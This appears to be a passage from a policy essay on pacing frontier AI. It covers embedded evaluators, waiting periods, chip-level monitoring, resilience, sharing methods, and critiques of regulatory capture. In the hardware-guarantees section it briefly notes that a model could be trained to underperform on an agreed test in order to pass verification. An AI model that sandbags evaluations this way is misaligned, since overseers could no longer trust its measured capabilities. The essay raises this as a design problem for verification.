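Larsen and colleagues still support the limit. They think a temporary delay is worth having unless the catch-up afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good, and that governments might lift the limit slowly or never. They would prefer to combine it with a limit on algorithmic research, which would be the direct remedy but is also the hardest to verify, because the research may consist of small experiments and conversations. Other ways of slowing down also leave stockpiles. Under a cap on research compute, a company keeps idle chips that it can turn back to research, and under a delay in using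 new models, it keeps the models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator working inside a company could notice a jump that never shows in a public model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would require every frontier company to admit "embedded evaluators" with roughly the access of an employee. These evaluators would judge whether the company's safety practices are adequate and check that the practices work as described. Anthropic has already begun to admit some. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says they will come from several organisations and lists what they would verify, including how much AI research AI itself performs and how the company divides its compute.

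METR's work at Anthropic is the closest thing to a test of whether outside evaluators would notice a jump. METR's researchers could tell that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, so they should also have been able to see a fivefold jump. An evaluator could even measure a jump directly by asking the company to match an old model's score with its new methods and checking how much less compute it used.

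The finding might not reach anyone who could act on it, because Anthropic could redact METR's report and did so heavily. METR kept the right to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. A similar arrangement could let an evaluator publish the size of a gain while keeping the method secret. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

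Evaluators who look only for safety risks could miss a threat to the balance of power. Under Amodei's plan, the government could block training or a release that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. But a company might make a fivefold efficiency gain with excellent safety practices, and an evaluator who did the job perfectly would have nothing to report. To protect a balance, the law would have to require evaluators to report large private leads even when they found no safety problem, and someone would have to decide how the government should respond.

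Evaluators in American companies also don't help the Chinese government learn whether it has fallen behind, unless it trusts them. The arrangement is voluntary so far. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which American companies have signed, advocates similar steps across the industry.

### A waiting period and the diffusion lag

Amodei's other main proposal is a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. For an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to help build later ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. The table compares the 60-to-90-day wait with the time rivals have taken to catch up.

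| How far behind the rival is | Lag in days | Share of the lag covered by 60 days | By 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical stay of one model at the top of the index (seven weeks) | 49 | all of it | all of it |
| Open models in early 2026 (four months) | 122 | 49% | 74% |
| Upper end of the usual estimates (eight months) | 243 | 25% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, counted from OpenAI's private discovery (14 months) | 426 | 14% | 21% |

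Among the leading American companies, a wait of two or three months could outlast a normal lead. A rival with fewer chips would need longer to catch up, and much longer if the leader had kept its method secret. The wait helps rivals only if they don't have to wait too. Amodei's wording seems to exempt a model that only matches what the leader already has, so rivals might not have to wait, but a law would have to say what "significantly greater" is measured against.

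Forecasters who have modelled the waiting period expect it to delay advanced AI by weeks or months, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he calls generous. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't independent.

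A fivefold gain in efficiency would not itself trigger the wait, because it is a method that the company's researchers could keep using with the models they already had. The company could also sell a new model, or use it for hacking, on the day it was finished. The wait covers only one use of a new model, though it is the use that could turn a lead of months into a much larger one.

A waiting period before researchers can use a new model holds up better than a compute cap when research speeds up. Suppose efficiency improves sixfold a year. Sixty days of progress is then a factor of about 1.3, so a 60-day wait leaves researchers with a model slightly behind the best. If research speeds up tenfold, 60 days of progress is a factor of 19, and the same wait leaves them much further behind. A compute cap becomes less restrictive as methods improve. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment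 lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps on research compute as equal to waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more lasting benefits.

### Guarantees between states

Two governments that don't trust each other's evaluators might trust monitoring hardware built into AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes adding a processor to AI chips to monitor their use, inside an enclosure that resists tampering or makes it evident. Anyone could inspect the design, and states could update the rules the processor enforces as circumstances changed.

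Whether this safeguard survives a jump depends on the rule the device enforces. If the rule limits the size of training runs, a fivefold gain in efficiency loosens it just as it loosens a law, and the chip would correctly report that its owner had stayed under the limit. A limit on a finished model's test score would work better. In principle, the device could confirm that the model had taken an agreed test and scored below an agreed level, without revealing to the other state how the model was trained. A state could then prove that it had not pulled ahead, which it can't do now without giving away its methods. The owner could still train a model to do badly on the test, so the states would have to agree on a test that is hard to fail deliberately.

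The assumption that the developer uses chips it already has is a problem here, because millions of chips are running without such a device. Until states refitted or replaced them, a guarantee would cover only part of each side's compute, and a developer would naturally try a new method on the rest.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop the means to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster whatever course AI took. The plan doesn't require anyone to monitor or limit AI development, and Frelinger and Mueller say it is neither a way to win the race to AGI nor a way to slow it. They draw on the changes that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. It was least dangerous when each side's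 forces could survive an attack, because neither side then had to guess what the other was about to do.

Resilience is the most robust of the proposals against a secret fivefold gain, because backups, dispersed data centres and well-patched software are just as useful when the rival's method is unknown. Resilience also gives frightened leaders less reason to attack on suspicion. But countering a weapon takes some idea of what the weapon is, and a jump shortens the time between a rival first having it and being able to use it. Defences designed after the surprise lag like every other response, so resilience works to the extent that the defences are general and already in place.

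Frelinger and Mueller also address their advice to the United States. A country with less money could follow it, but would have fewer data centres to disperse and less research to fall back on. Resilience also doesn't help keep companies competitive with each other.

### Secrecy and sharing

Good security around a new method preserves its owner's lead. Without that security, rivals soon get the method and the balance recovers, but people who want to misuse the method get it too.

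A simple model shows how much security could matter. Suppose a rival has a chance *r* each month of discovering the method independently and a chance *l* of getting it through a leak or theft. The method then stays private for about 1/(*r* + *l*) months on average. With *r* at 5 percent and *l* at 20 percent, that is four months. If the leader's security cuts *l* to 2 percent, it is about 14 months, which gives the leader more than three times as long to use its advantage.

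Good security can still help preserve the balance after a jump. Weak security is a poor way to spread a discovery, even for someone who wants it to spread, because theft spreads it unevenly. If a method leaks from the smallest of three developers to the largest, the third is much worse off than if it hadn't leaked. Weak security also benefits states with excellent spies more than states without them, and it probably leaves companies open to sabotage as well as theft.

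Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown could ease the conflict, because it would also slow China by leaving Chinese companies with less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This works best where most of the follower's progress comes from the leader. Parrack would use the slower period to strengthen security to protect whatever lead remained.

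Deliberate sharing is the only measure that directly cancels a private jump. A company might sell rivals access to its new model. They could then use the model and perhaps distil it, but they would still have their old methods and depend on the seller. If the company instead shared the method itself, everyone's effective compute would be five times its level before the jump, and each developer's share of the total would return to what it was.

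Forced sharing has a precedent in the 1956 antitrust settlement that required AT&T, which then ran most telephones in the United States, to license its existing patents without royalties. Regulators could see what there was to license because patents are public. But someone has to find a training method that exists only in a company's code before anyone can order the company to share it, so forced sharing of such methods depends on evaluators or whistleblowers.

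Sharing the new method also has drawbacks. Companies would spend less on looking for better methods if they had to give them away, though someone who wants a slower race may not mind that. Each recipient is another place from which the method can leak. Sharing also restores the inequalities that existed before the jump. The developer with half of the chips keeps half of the effective compute, and the United States keeps its nine-to-one advantage over China. Pachocki voluntarily made a similar tradeoff on a small scale when he decided to publish OpenAI's loss figures. He accepted that competitors would learn where OpenAI stood because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

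### Who gains from the rules

Critics say the companies asking for these rules would benefit from them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, usually by raising costs that small competitors can't pay.

Safeguards can favor companies that are already ahead. Audits, risk assessments and resident evaluators cost about the same for a company with one strong model as for one with ten, so they burden newcomers most. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also notes some odd timing. Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive called for a slowdown, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement that slows everyone in proportion also preserves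 the order in which they started. If one company had a private fivefold advantage when the agreement began, the agreement would protect that company from rivals who hoped to overtake it by spending more.

Parts of the plan weaken Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. The waiting period applies to models that advance the frontier, so it falls hardest on whoever is ahead. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei says that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. An industry trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite on both. Sacks's charge is stronger against the plan's fixed costs than against its speed limits. Exempting small developers would answer much of it, but would leave a small developer that made a large jump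 unmonitored.

The power to block a model carries a different danger, which is that a government could misuse it. Amodei wants a defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but expects contested judgement calls, because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. A government that had just tried to punish Anthropic over a contract might use the power against a company it disliked, or spare one it relied on. Giving one government this choice would concentrate power in that government instead of in a developer, which is still a problem for someone who wants a balance.

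Other critics think the measures are too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and says a 14-day wait amounts to slowing to 85. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because making the risks very small would take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The two sides disagree about how long safety research needs, and an efficiency jump sharpens the disagreement, because a country that had paused could not tell whether its rival's quiet laboratories had also paused.

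Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody has settled what pacing means, so opponents attack things its supporters don't want and supporters promise benefits it might not bring. He expects governments to try some form of it soon anyway, and to adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one. Going by the fivefold test, the most tempting flawed version is a single number written into law, such as 10^26 operations, because it is the easiest to write down, but it would also be the first to go out of date.
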